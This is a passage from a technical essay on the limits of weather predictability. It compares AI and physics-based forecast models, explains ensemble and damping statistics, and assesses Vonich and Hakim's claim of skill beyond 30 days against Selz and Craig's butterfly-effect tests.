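| 15 days | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Falls to 0.6 on | day 9.2 | day 10 | day 9.7 |

These are estimates, not published scores, and the day 15 row is the least certain because it lies beyond both fitted points. But the crossing times agree well with direct measurements. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the correlation fell to 0.6 after 9.1 days for a neural network they trained and after 9.3 days for Huawei's Pangu-Weather model. Zhang and colleagues' figure for ECMWF's physics-based model was about ten days.

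The typical model's correlation falls by 0.07 in the first five days and by another 0.42 in the next five. Extrapolating from the first five days would therefore greatly overestimate how long forecasts remain skillful.

Extending the curve to day 60 gives a correlation of about one hundred-millionth. Distinguishing that from zero would take some 40 quadrillion independent forecasts. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and slow influences such as ocean temperatures would contribute much more than this to a real correlation, but they are little help in predicting how one day's weather will differ from the next.

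### How much AI models have gained

Estimates of the AI models' advantage vary. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) found a gain of about one day over the physics-based model, three times the gain that Haiden and colleagues found. The comparison used versions of the physics-based model that ECMWF has since upgraded. Haiden and colleagues also note that the gap tends to close over time unless developers retrain the AI models on more recent data. In *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reports an extra day of skill for its AI ensemble, and still better results from a hybrid that combines AI and physics-based forecasts.

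The useful range of forecasts grew from seven days to about ten over thirty years, so a gain of one day equals about a decade of progress. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) shows that the error of ECMWF's five-day forecasts of temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, has fallen by 40 per cent since 1985. AIFS cuts it by a further 10 per cent. Errors in temperature near the ground have fallen more slowly, by 25 per cent in 30 years.

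The twin experiments suggest that the lead time of useful forecasts would stop growing at two to three weeks. Even if it kept growing by one day per decade, a useful forecast for day 60 would be five centuries away.

### Temperature, wind, rain and storms

The height of the 500 hPa surface is about the easiest thing to forecast, because it is smooth and depends mostly on large weather systems. The things people on the ground care about become unpredictable sooner.

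Haiden gives five-day correlations for temperature two metres above the ground of 0.88 in the US Midwest and 0.76 in Siberia. By the estimates above, the correlation for 500 hPa height does not fall to 0.76 until about day 8. Siberia's temperatures vary only 20 per cent more than the Midwest's, but the typical forecast error is 70 per cent larger. Some of the worst errors occur in winter, when a shallow layer of very cold air can form near the ground.

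Only part of this error comes from chaos. In a comparison of forecasts over Europe, Magnusson distinguishes the loss of predictability from biases, errors already present at short range, and representativeness errors, which arise because a thermometer measures one spot while a model gives the average for a grid box. For near-surface temperature, these other errors make up a substantial part of the total. Better models and local corrections can reduce them without making the weather predictable any further ahead.

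Wind is harder to forecast than height because small eddies contribute more to it. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* explains that the energy spectrum of height falls off more steeply towards small scales than that of wind, so less of the height field's energy is in the small features that become unpredictable first.

Rain is even harder to forecast. ECMWF tracks the lead time at which each of its rain scores falls below a set level. Haiden and colleagues report that the score for a single forecast falls below its level after three to four days, and the scores for probability forecasts after about seven. ECMWF chose these levels to monitor its own progress, so they are not equivalent to a correlation of 0.6. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS extends the lead time of rain forecasts by up to a day.

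These scores do not cover individual thunderstorms, because global models barely resolve them. In Leung and colleagues' calculation, features 5 to 10 km across became unpredictable within about 11 hours. Forecasters can predict days ahead that a region will have thunderstorms, because that depends on the large-scale weather, but not which town will be hit.

Tropical cyclones are much larger and last for days. In ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, the typical error in the position of their centres three days ahead has fallen to just under 150 km. Haiden and colleagues found that AIFS predicts their positions with the same accuracy half a day further ahead, but makes the cyclones too weak.

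A small error does not always indicate skill. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* reports errors of only about 10 to 22 m in the tropical 500 hPa height up to day 10, far below those elsewhere. The height hardly varies in the tropics, so a forecast of the climatological average has small errors too.

### Why smoother forecasts have smaller errors

For a forecast whose anomalies have standard deviation $s_f$, when the observed ones have standard deviation $s_a$, the error variance without bias is

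$$E^2 = s_f^2 + s_a^2 - 2r\,s_f s_a$$

We can check the formula against Haiden's figures. For Siberia, $s_f = 6.55$ °C, $s_a = 7.07$ °C and $r = 0.76$ give an error of 4.74 °C, the same as the measured value. For the Midwest, the formula gives 2.85 °C, and the measured value is 2.74 °C.

If both standard deviations equal $\sigma$, this becomes $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, which exceeds the error variance of climatology once $r$ falls below 0.5. A forecaster can avoid this by shrinking the forecast anomalies. Multiplying them by a factor $c$ changes the error variance to

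$$\sigma^2(1 + c^2 - 2rc)$$

This is smallest at $c = r$, where it equals $\sigma^2(1-r^2)$. If the model predicts 10 °C above normal and the correlation at that lead time is 0.3, the best single forecast is 3 °C above normal. A forecast damped this way is never worse on average than climatology, but it approaches climatology as the correlation falls.

The mean of an ensemble is more accurate than a single member. Suppose that the real weather is as likely to resemble any one member as any other. Each member's anomaly then has a part that all members share, with variance $r\sigma^2$, and a part that differs between members, with variance $(1-r)\sigma^2$. Averaging many members cancels the differing part and leaves the shared part. The error variance of the mean is $\sigma^2(1-r)$, half that of a single member, and its correlation with the real weather is $\sqrt r$.

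In the example town, where daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 °C, the typical errors would be:

| Correlation of a single forecast | Single forecast | The same, damped | Mean of a very large ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 °C | 2.2 °C | 1.6 °C |
| 0.6 | 4.5 °C | 4.0 °C | 3.2 °C |
| 0.5 | 5.0 °C | 4.3 °C | 3.5 °C |
| 0.2 | 6.3 °C | 4.9 °C | 4.5 °C |
| 0 | 7.1 °C | 5.0 °C | 5.0 °C |

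The ensemble mean still has a correlation of 0.6 when single forecasts have fallen to 0.36. On the curve for a typical AI model, the mean therefore drops to 0.6 after 11.5 days, compared with 9.2 days for a single forecast. But averaging also smooths the forecast. If half the members have a storm over Ireland and half have it over Norway, the mean has a weak area of low pressure stretched across both, which is not weather that could actually happen.

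Forecasts from AI models can become smooth for the same reason, even when a model makes only one. Developers often train these models to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of all the futures consistent with the starting state. A storm in the wrong place also adds to the error twice, once where the model put it and once where it was. For features of equal strength, a displacement of 50 km adds more than a thousand times as much squared error at a wavelength of 200 km as at 8,000 km. The model therefore scores better by leaving out a small feature than by guessing its position.

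*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* found this smoothing in all seven models trained on squared error, although their designs were very different. By day 5, their forecasts of the 500 hPa height had less than half the real energy at wavelengths below about 500 km, and by day 15 at wavelengths below about 1,300 km. The three models trained with other objectives kept their fine detail. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which Subich and colleagues changed only the training objective of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's model, and the finest scale it represented realistically shrank from 1,250 km to 160 km.

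Some of the AI models' advantage in these scores may therefore come from smoothing out uncertain detail. Haiden and colleagues found that the correlations of AIFS and GraphCast lie between those of a single physics-based forecast and those of the physics-based ensemble's mean, as one would expect of partly smoothed forecasts. Smoothing cannot explain all of the advantage, because AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, and ECMWF's AI ensemble, which keeps its fine detail, outperforms the physics-based one.

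### What an ensemble adds

Averaging an ensemble's forecasts discards most of the information in them. Probabilities calculated from the individual members can be useful well after any single forecast has become worse than climatology.

Suppose the correlation of single forecasts for the example town has dropped to 0.2. A single forecast now has a typical error of 6.3 °C, so the average for the date would be a better guide. But the ensemble members still share a fifth of their variance, so the ensemble mean varies from one forecast to the next with a standard deviation of 2.2 °C. When the mean is 2.2 °C above normal, the chance that the day will be in the warmest third of the climatological range is about 51 per cent instead of 33. A power company that makes many decisions based on such forecasts could profit from that difference.

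Ensembles also identify some of the occasions on which a forecast deserves more trust. Haiden shows that the spread is a useful guide to how the average error over a large area changes from day to day. The ensembles themselves have become more reliable too. According to Haiden and colleagues, the share of five-day ensemble forecasts with a large temperature error fell from about 7 per cent to 3 per cent in 20 years. (They count an error as large when a score that compares the whole range of forecast temperatures with the observed one exceeds 5 °C.)

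Buizza and Leutbecher found that this advantage ends after 16 to 23 days for forecasts of single moments and grid points. It lasted longer in their study for averages over larger areas and longer periods. Averaging cancels the small, fast variations that become unpredictable first and keeps more of the large, slow ones.

More recent results from ECMWF are consistent with this. Haiden reports on an index that compares the ensemble with climatology to warn of unusual temperatures. In forecasts for seven-day periods, the index had some skill as far as week 5. Its skill dropped most between week 2 and the seven-day period that begins half a week later. Skill has shown no clear trend since 2020.

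Haiden and colleagues report that in recent winters, ECMWF's forecasts of cold spells in weeks 3 and 4 did much better than persistence, which they had not done before. This was partly because persistence did unusually badly, apparently because those winters lacked the long-lasting high-pressure systems that hold the weather in place.

### Orrell's objection: bad models rather than chaos

The mathematician David Orrell has argued that wrong models cause much of the loss of skill in these curves, which most accounts attribute to the growth of initial errors. His argument in *Role of the metric in forecast error growth* (Orrell, 2002) starts from the shape of the error curve. If chaos dominated, errors should grow exponentially at first, and the curve should bend upwards. In ECMWF's forecasts at the time, errors in the 500 hPa height grew roughly linearly. When Orrell measured errors in total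 energy, which includes wind and temperature at all levels, the curve bent downwards.

To estimate the model's contribution, he used a quantity called drift. One starts the model from the analysis, runs it for six hours, records how far it has moved away from the next analysis, and starts again from there. The drift is the sum of these short misses, with their directions taken into account:

$$d(t) = \int_0^t \left[F(a(s)) - \dot a(s)\right]ds$$

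Here $a(s)$ is the analysed state of the atmosphere, $\dot a(s)$ is its actual rate of change, and $F(a(s))$ is the rate of change the model gives for that state. Each run is too short for chaos to amplify errors much. If the runs' errors point in unrelated directions, their sum grows as the square root of time, like a random walk, so its curve rises less and less steeply. Measured by total energy, the drift matched the whole forecast error for the first two days and accounted for most of it up to day 3.

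This seems to conflict with experiments in which errors in the 500 hPa height doubled in 1.5 days or less. Orrell argues that the doubling time looked so short because those experiments measured only one variable. He built a small test model with 8 slow, large-scale variables and 32 fast, small-scale ones. With Lorenz's method of comparing forecasts started a day apart, errors in the slow variables doubled in just under two days. When he disturbed only the slow variables, their errors hardly grew. The rapid growth came from errors that the faulty model had introduced into the fast variables during the first day and that then spread to the slow ones. Errors in the fast variables took a little over three days to double.

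Orrell considered another explanation for the downward bend, that small-scale errors grow very fast and saturate, leaving slower growth at larger scales. He thought it would be a coincidence for this to produce a square-root curve, and he noted that the drift was about the same with 24-hour steps as with six-hour steps. He also wrote that there seemed to be no experimental evidence that growth rates change so drastically over time.

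Judt's simulations now provide such evidence, because errors in them grew far faster in the first two days than later. But this evidence applies only to errors much smaller than those in today's forecasts, which grow mainly in the large-scale weather from the start. Judt's result therefore weakens Orrell's argument but does not refute it.

Sun and colleagues compared ECMWF's operational ensemble with a perfect-model one and found that the growth rates differed noticeably only in the first two days. This suggests that model faults matter most early in the forecast, which is compatible with Orrell's finding about the first few days but not with the idea that model error drives the whole decline in skill.

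AI models replace the equations Orrell criticised with relationships learned from data. If faults in those equations were the main obstacle, one might expect a large jump in skill, but the gain has been between a third of a day and a day. The ten models in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* also differ by only about three days in when they fall to 0.6. This evidence is imperfect, since all ten learned mostly from the same reanalysis and may share its faults. A poor model can still ruin a forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran all four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance in steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. The one-hour version fell to 0.6 after 2.0 days, and the 24-hour version after 9.3.

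This disagreement makes little difference to the claim about day 60. Orrell accepted that errors level off after a couple of weeks, and errors in the twin experiments reach saturation with no model error at all. Suppose he was right about slower growth, errors double every three days, and someone built a perfect model. By Lorenz's equation, a forecast that started with an error of 10 per cent of saturation would fall to a correlation of 0.6 after about 12 days, and one that started with 1 per cent after about 22. To stay above 0.6 until day 60, a forecast would have to start with an error of less than two millionths of saturation, or about 0.00001 °C in the example town.

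## AI weather models and the claim of skill beyond 30 days

AI models have lengthened routine forecasts by about a day at most, but one experiment with such a model suggests that the weather may be predictable for about twice as long as the usual limit. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) produced forecasts of real weather that stayed useful for almost four weeks. They already knew what the weather had been when they made these forecasts, and the dispute is over what such forecasts can prove. If Vonich and Hakim are right, the finite-time limit in premise 4 either doesn't exist or is much longer than the twin experiments indicate.

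### Searching for a better initial condition

GraphCast learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a forecast model. The version Vonich and Hakim used has a 1° grid (about 110 km) and 13 vertical levels. It takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and computes the state six hours after the second. During training, an algorithm compares this output with ERA5, calculates how a small change in each of the model's 36.7 million parameters would affect the error, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. After many repetitions on the weather of 1979 to 2015, the model makes good six-hour forecasts. Feeding its output back in as input produces longer forecasts.

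Vonich and Hakim turned this procedure around. They left the trained parameters alone and adjusted the initial condition instead:

1. Run GraphCast forward from the ERA5 states for the chosen date.
2. Compare the forecast with the weather that ERA5 records for the following days, and add up the errors.
3. Trace the total error back through every six-hour step, to find how it depends on each number in the initial condition.
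4. Change the initial condition slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat.

If $x_i$ is the initial condition after $i$ rounds and $\mathcal L$ is the total error, each round computes

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial x_i}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the change. This is gradient descent, the method that also trains the model. Vonich and Hakim widened the window of later weather in stages until it covered 14 days, or 56 steps of the model.

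They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. On day 10, the mean squared error was on average 86 per cent lower than in GraphCast forecasts from the unadjusted ERA5 states, so the typical error (its square root) was about 63 per cent lower. The reduction in mean squared error ranged from 77 to 91 per cent across the starting times.

Windows longer than 14 days helped little in single-precision arithmetic, which carries 24 significant binary digits, because later days require ever finer adjustments to the initial conditions. Vonich and Hakim therefore switched to double precision, which carries 53 digits, for 61 cases spread over the year, and extended the window to 32 days, the longest that computer memory allowed. The anomaly correlation for the 500 hPa height stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5 and remained statistically distinguishable from that of the unadjusted forecasts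 until day 33. On average, the adjusted forecasts were as accurate on day 15 as the unadjusted ones were on day 5.

The adjustments typically changed the 850 hPa temperature by about 0.3 °C and the 500 hPa height by about 5 m, which is comparable to the errors in an ordinary analysis.

### Forecasts made with hindsight

All these forecasts used information from after their start dates. Day 27.5 lies inside the 32-day window, so the correlation on that day measures how closely Vonich and Hakim could fit GraphCast to weather they already knew.

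The 14-day cases allow a fairer test because nothing after day 14 influenced the initial condition. After that day, errors again grew rapidly, at about the rate seen early in an ordinary forecast. The advantage had disappeared by around day 30, roughly 16 days after the last weather used in the fit, which is about the usual limit for forecasts.

Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they have no way to identify such starts in real time. The American Meteorological Society's *AMS Science Preview* notes that finding one could substantially increase the lead time of forecasts. But Vonich and Hakim's results suggest that a shortcut is unlikely. Adding the average of all 732 adjustments to every start reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent, so nearly all of the improvement came from changes specific to the date. The correlation between the adjustments for one time and those for a later time also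 falls to about a third within a day and a half, so a forecaster could not simply reuse last week's corrections.

Vonich and Hakim define the limit as the time after which no adjustment to the starting conditions reduces the error. This can be much later than the limit measured in a twin experiment, which is the time at which the difference between two nearly identical runs stops growing.

### Why good starts can exist for unpredictable weather

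Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors limited forecasts to two weeks, no initial conditions should give a skilful forecast beyond that time. This doesn't follow, because the limit doesn't apply to a forecast that starts from exact conditions, and when the model is imperfect, slightly wrong initial conditions can sometimes compensate for what it leaves out.

Take a number that doubles at each step, keep only the part after the decimal point, and add a small random kick $\eta_n$ every time:

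$$x_{n+1} = 2x_n + \eta_n$$

Suppose that no kick is larger than 0.001. A forecaster who knows $x_0$ exactly but cannot foresee the kicks loses track of the number after about ten steps, because by then the early kicks have grown several hundredfold. Someone who learns the kicks afterwards can calculate an adjusted start:

$$x_0' = x_0 + \frac{\eta_0}{2} + \frac{\eta_1}{4} + \frac{\eta_2}{8} + \dots$$

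Starting from $x_0'$, the doubling rule without kicks stays within 0.001 of the real sequence for as many steps as the sum covers. The adjustment is also no larger than 0.001. This close fit does not make the sequence more predictable, because the right adjustment depends on kicks that had not happened when the sequence began.

This is a case of shadowing, like the exact solution that stays close to a rounded computer run. In the atmosphere, the kicks would be the effects of thunderstorms and other small features missing from GraphCast. The thirtieth kick is divided by about a billion before it is added to the sum, so a long window requires many digits. Vonich and Hakim ran into this difficulty with single precision. In the example, as in their 14-day cases, the forecast begins to fail once the window ends.

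The growth of errors inside the window also suggests that the adjustments cancelled errors that would otherwise have appeared later. Between day 2.5 and day 14, the mean squared error of the adjusted forecasts took 5.8 days to double. Vonich and Hakim also ran an identical-twin experiment with GraphCast, in which errors doubled about once a day after an initial decline. (This also appears to be a doubling of variance, because the errors levelled off at around twice the climatological value.) If the adjusted starts had simply been closer to the truth, their remaining errors should have grown at about the same rate as in the twin experiment, but they grew almost six times more slowly.

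GraphCast is much more complicated than the doubling rule, so this doesn't prove that its adjusted starts work the same way. But it does make the existence of such starts only weak evidence against a two-week limit.

### How much of the adjustment is real

If the adjusted starts describe the atmosphere better than ERA5 does, they should also improve the forecasts of other models. Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather from all 732. The improvement was greatest on day 4, when the mean squared error was 21 per cent lower on average, compared with 62 per cent lower for GraphCast. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. In an earlier study of the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, the two models had improved by similar amounts. Vonich and Hakim took this as a sign that model error was not very important, but the larger sample does not support that conclusion.

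Much of the adjustment therefore corrects GraphCast's own faults. In 2025 Vonich and Hakim estimated "crudely" that model error was twice as large as error in the initial condition. In their 2026 revision they dropped the ratio and wrote that the truly optimal analyses remain unknown. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Pangu-Weather, which uses only one of the two starting states and has no input for vertical motion or rain. It also works on a finer grid, so they had to interpolate the starting states.

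Part of the adjustment probably corrects a real error in ERA5. On average, the adjustment strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5. But a better description of the tropics does not by itself make it possible to forecast the weather on a particular day a month ahead.

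A more serious worry is that the adjusted starts are adversarial inputs, tiny changes tailored to exploit quirks of a neural network. With image classifiers, changing a few pixels can be enough to produce a wrong label. Vonich and Hakim give several reasons to doubt this explanation:

- Adversarial attacks try to increase a network's error, while their method reduces it.
- The error has a clear floor. Ten times as many rounds of adjustment brought no appreciable improvement.
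- In one test, they began the search from a random state drawn from climatology instead of the correct date, and still ended up with nearly the same initial condition.
- The two adjusted states contain only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the 128 states of a 32-day window, which leaves limited room for overfitting.
- The method also worked in 12 cases with MERRA-2, a different reanalysis, for both the starts and the later weather.

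The first reason is weak, because an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer also minimises an error, the distance from that answer. The other reasons are better, because they show that the search has a stable solution and does not depend on peculiarities of ERA5. The figure of 1.6 per cent probably exaggerates how tightly the data constrain the fit, because weather maps six hours apart are very similar. A stable solution also need not be the true state of the atmosphere. In the doubling example, a long window has only one good adjusted start, to within a tiny margin, and it is not the real one. In *30-day forecast?*, a news story for *Science*, Voosen (2025) reports that outside experts also cautioned that the adjusted starts may not match the true atmosphere.

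Smoothing explains little of the result. Vonich and Hakim note that GraphCast's ten-day forecasts vary only 7 per cent less than ECMWF's analyses, and the anomaly correlation, which smoothing inflates less easily, also gives a limit of about 30 days.

### The missing fast growth of small errors

GraphCast could be a poor guide to the limit if errors grow differently in it than in the atmosphere. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested this with Pangu-Weather. Initial errors as large as those in real analyses grew much as they do in physics-based models. Tiny initial errors, however, did not show the rapid early growth that occurs in physics-based models. If the atmosphere behaved as Pangu-Weather does, there would be no limit to how far ahead the weather could be predicted.

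In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) repeated the test with six AI models and compared them with ICON, a physics-based model developed by the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. Each model made five forecasts from 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America. The forecasts' starting conditions differed by only 0.1 per cent of ECMWF's estimated uncertainty.

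The energy of the differences between ICON's forecasts on a 2.5 km grid grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. The growth began at small scales, in areas of rain, and spread outwards with the air flowing out of the storms. After two days, it slowed to one doubling per day. To look for a limit to prediction, Selz and Craig also ran the AI models and coarser versions of ICON for 45 days from starting differences of various sizes. They defined the limit as the time when the energy of the differences reached a quarter of its saturated level.

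| Model | Early growth of tiny errors | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|
| ICON, 20 to 80 km grids | Fast, mainly where it rains | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather and Aurora | Slow | None |
| FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, on ordinary processors | Slow | None |
| FourCastNet and GenCast, on graphics processors | Slightly faster, from numerical noise | Unclear |
| NeuralGCM, on graphics processors | Fast, from numerical noise | About 17 days |
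| GraphCast, on ordinary processors | Fast, from numerical noise | About 17 days |
| GraphCast, on graphics processors | Fast, from numerical noise | About 15 days |

The limits of 15 and 17 days are artefacts of computer arithmetic, although they resemble the familiar ones. Rounding disturbed the forecasts more than the tiny starting differences did. The errors appeared more or less evenly over the globe instead of where it was raining. In two of the models, the errors grew quickly on graphics processors, which calculate with lower precision, but not on ordinary processors.

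A coarse grid alone does not explain the missing error growth in the AI models. On its 80 km grid, ICON was about as smooth as most of them, yet small errors still grew quickly. NeuralGCM did no better than the other AI models, although it computes the large-scale winds with ordinary physical equations and uses a neural network only for the smaller processes.

All the AI models in this test were built to give a single forecast, except GenCast, which generates ensembles. Selz and Craig held GenCast's random numbers fixed to isolate the effect of the starting differences. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models designed for ensembles, with 50 five-day forecasts from each: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, NeuralGCM-ENS and ECMWF's AIFS-ENS. In all four, the largest errors gradually shifted to larger scales, as they should. At wavelengths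 of 4,000 km and more, the spread of the ensembles soon grew at the same rate as in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

At wavelengths around 400 km, NeuralGCM-ENS started with less than a tenth of the expected spread. The spread shrank during the first few hours and then stayed low, when it should have grown quickly to saturation. The other three models started with errors that were already saturated at this scale, so the experiment shows less about how very small errors would develop in them. Chen and colleagues used only one starting date, the same one as Selz and Craig, so the two results are not fully independent.

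AI models still show chaos, in that forecasts from nearly identical starting states move apart. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, found that models that remain stable in long runs still give distinct forecasts that depend on the initial state. However, the models seem to lack the faster growth of smaller errors, on which the finite-time limit depends. The weather they simulate may also be simpler than real weather. Fang and Mengaldo (2025), in *Dynamical errors in machine learning forecasts*, found that the estimated complexity of surface pressure patterns in GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecasts was systematically too low.

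### What coarse training data do

Selz and Craig blame the training data. The error in a reanalysis is about a thousand times as large as their smallest disturbances, so the data contain no examples of what such small disturbances do. A model trained to minimise its average error also tends to predict an average outcome, so it should give similar forecasts for two nearly identical starting states.

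Hassanzadeh and colleagues instead attribute the missing growth to coarse-graining, which removes small scales, short time intervals or whole variables from the training data. They found the same missing growth in AI models trained on the output of a simplified climate model, which contains no analysis errors.

Their clearest evidence comes from a test system, also devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables representing large-scale weather and 256 fast ones representing small-scale processes. They trained 12 neural networks of the same design on different selections of data from this system. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. Small errors in those variables grew at about an eighth of the true rate. A network trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but its forecasts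 of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate.

They explain that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small features on large ones without representing the small features themselves, so the fast-growing errors in those features cannot spoil the forecast. This would help explain why AI models are so accurate. It also means that a model can make excellent ten-day forecasts and still give the wrong limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

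Hassanzadeh and colleagues found further support by training networks to run backwards, computing yesterday's weather from today's. Backward forecasts should fail almost immediately, because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, and reversing these processes makes tiny errors grow rapidly. For the same reason, one can't tell from a lukewarm cup of coffee how the milk was swirling an hour ago. Yet a network trained on ERA5 kept a correlation above 0.6 for 6.5 days when predicting the past, compared with 9.1 days when predicting the future. A network that can do this has lost much of the small-scale physics of the atmosphere.

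The same trade-off may explain why forecasts from the one-hour version of Pangu-Weather are useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Errors in the 24-hour version grew at the same rate regardless of size, but in the one-hour version smaller errors grew faster and spread from small scales to large ones, much as they did in ICON.

This comparison is less convincing than the one with the test system. The one-hour version needs 24 times as many steps per day, and every step adds some error, so its forecasts could deteriorate for reasons unrelated to the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig note that Pangu-Weather's developers intended the short-step versions only to fill in the hours between longer steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues avoid calling the rapid growth the real butterfly effect. The growth did not always start where it was raining, and the one-hour version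 produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains.

### Two readings of the evidence

Selz and Craig conclude that AI models produce the wrong predictability limit and that physics-based models are more reliable on this question. In ICON, a physics-based model, early error growth occurs in the places and at the scales that theory predicts, while results from the AI models differ from one model to another and sometimes from one processor to another. Training on coarse data would produce AI models like these even if the real limit were two weeks.

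Vonich and Hakim suggest that the theory's limit is too strict. They think small-scale errors may grow fast but affect the large-scale weather only weakly, so that large-scale errors are the main limit on a forecast. If so, it would matter little that AI models lack this small-scale error growth. They stress that their forecasts matched the weather that occurred, whereas a twin experiment only compares one model run with another.

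Their view is worth taking seriously, partly because sceptics have been wrong about AI forecasting before. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require $10^{30}$ years of records, yet today's models work after training on about 40. They also warn that an AI model is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a physics-based model, since most of what meteorologists know about how tiny errors grow comes from simulations that have their own flaws.

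Still, the evidence favours Selz and Craig. A model that leaves out thunderstorms cannot show how strongly thunderstorms affect the rest of the weather. In Judt's simulations, which include large thunderstorms, errors of about 0.01 °C reached the large-scale highs and lows within about two days. The match with real weather also depends on hindsight, and hindsight could produce such a match even if the coupling between scales were strong.

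Even if Vonich and Hakim are right, a forecast for day 60 is still far from possible. In their twin experiment, errors doubled in amplitude about every two days from day 3 onwards. At that rate, a forecaster would have to know the right starting conditions to within about 0.00000001 °C to keep the temperature error in the example town below 5 °C on day 60. Even with that precision, GraphCast could not make the forecast, because it becomes unstable in runs longer than about 45 days.

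### A test in a simulated atmosphere

Vonich and Hakim propose testing adjusted starting conditions in physics-based models. This would be useful, but if the forecasts failed to improve, the differences between the models could be the reason, as with Pangu-Weather.

A more decisive experiment would apply their method to a simulated atmosphere whose predictability limit is known. Researchers would run a physics-based model such as ICON for about 40 days and treat the result as the real weather. They would add realistic errors to its initial state, then adjust that state until GraphCast's forecast matched the simulated weather as closely as possible. Twin runs of ICON would establish the predictability limit independently. Selz and Craig estimated it at 12 to 13 days from runs on grids of 20 to 80 km, so the experiment would not need an extremely fine grid.

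If the adjusted forecasts stayed above a correlation of 0.6 for four weeks, the result from 2020 would no longer be evidence against the two-week limit, because the same method would have appeared to beat the limit in a simulated atmosphere that certainly has one. If they fell below 0.6 after about two weeks, while the same method kept working for four weeks on real weather, the real atmosphere would appear more predictable than the simulated one. That would be strong evidence for Vonich and Hakim's claim, provided that GraphCast could represent ICON's weather as well as ERA5's. Researchers might first have to retrain GraphCast on ICON's output, although the MERRA-2 cases suggest that the method works despite some mismatch.

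Researchers could also check the adjusted initial states directly in the simulation, because every value in it is recorded, whereas nobody knows the true initial state of the real atmosphere. Adjustments that moved the initial state closer to the true one would be real corrections, but any that improved the forecast without doing so would only be steering GraphCast towards a known result.

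## What can be forecast two months ahead

Forecasters can't predict individual storms two months ahead, but they can say something about conditions that change slowly. The equatorial Pacific will probably be about as warm in two months as it is now, and land in a severe drought will probably still be dry. Knowing this improves a forecast for a whole season much more than a forecast for a single day.

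### Lorenz's two kinds of prediction

In 1975 Lorenz accepted that nobody could predict the daily sequence of weather a season ahead, and asked whether one could still predict that the next winter would be colder than normal. He divided climate predictions into two kinds. The first kind starts from the present and follows events in order, as a forecast of a cold winter does. The second kind describes how the statistics of the weather would change under a different condition, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air, regardless of when or whether that condition arises.

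Some later papers, such as the review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), use "first kind" for predictability that comes from the initial state of the atmosphere. Once that predictability is mostly gone, forecast skill comes from shifts in the odds of aggregate outcomes, such as the chance that a season's rainfall will exceed some threshold.

A seasonal forecast combines Lorenz's two kinds of prediction. The forecaster predicts that a stretch of ocean will stay warm, then works out how weather over a warm ocean differs from weather over a normal one. Lorenz reasoned that if the difference is not trivial, a forecaster can replace climatology with the average weather for the expected ocean pattern. This should give some skill for as long as the ocean pattern is predictable. If the ocean changes slowly enough, the forecaster can assume that it will stay as it is.

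The rapid growth of small errors does little harm to such a forecast. Lorenz wrote that its success depends on how slowly large errors approach their limiting size, and that models showing how quickly storms become unpredictable may reveal little about this. He also saw no reason for climate prediction to have a single limit. Annual averages might be predictable two years ahead, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead. His safest example was a forecast that the next ice age would not begin within a century.

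He also saw why such skill would be hard to establish. Weather under a single ocean pattern varies much more than the averages for different patterns do. For example, the average of 20 past winters with a warm Pacific is uncertain by about 0.22 standard deviations of a single winter, which is nearly half of a shift of 0.5. Models can supply larger samples, but in 1975 they probably needed a prohibitive amount of computing.

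### Why averages outlast daily weather

Suppose that a day's departure from climatology has a slow part $S$, which stays the same all season, and a fast part $W_d$, which is ordinary weather:

$$T_d = S + W_d$$

In the example town, daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 °C. If the slow part has a standard deviation of 1 °C, the fast part has one of $\sqrt{25-1}$, or 4.9 °C. Suppose also that, on average, two thirds of the fast part carries over from one day to the next. A forecaster knows $S$ exactly but nothing about $W_d$. Averaging over more days cancels more of the fast part:

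| Period of the forecast | Standard deviation of the unpredictable part | Correlation between forecast and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 4.9 °C | 0.20 |
| One week | 3.4 °C | 0.28 |
| One month | 1.9 °C | 0.46 |
| 90-day season | 1.1 °C | 0.66 |

For a single day, the typical forecast error is 4.9 °C, only slightly below the 5.0 °C error of climatology. With the same information, the typical error for the season is 1.1 °C, compared with 1.5 °C for climatology.

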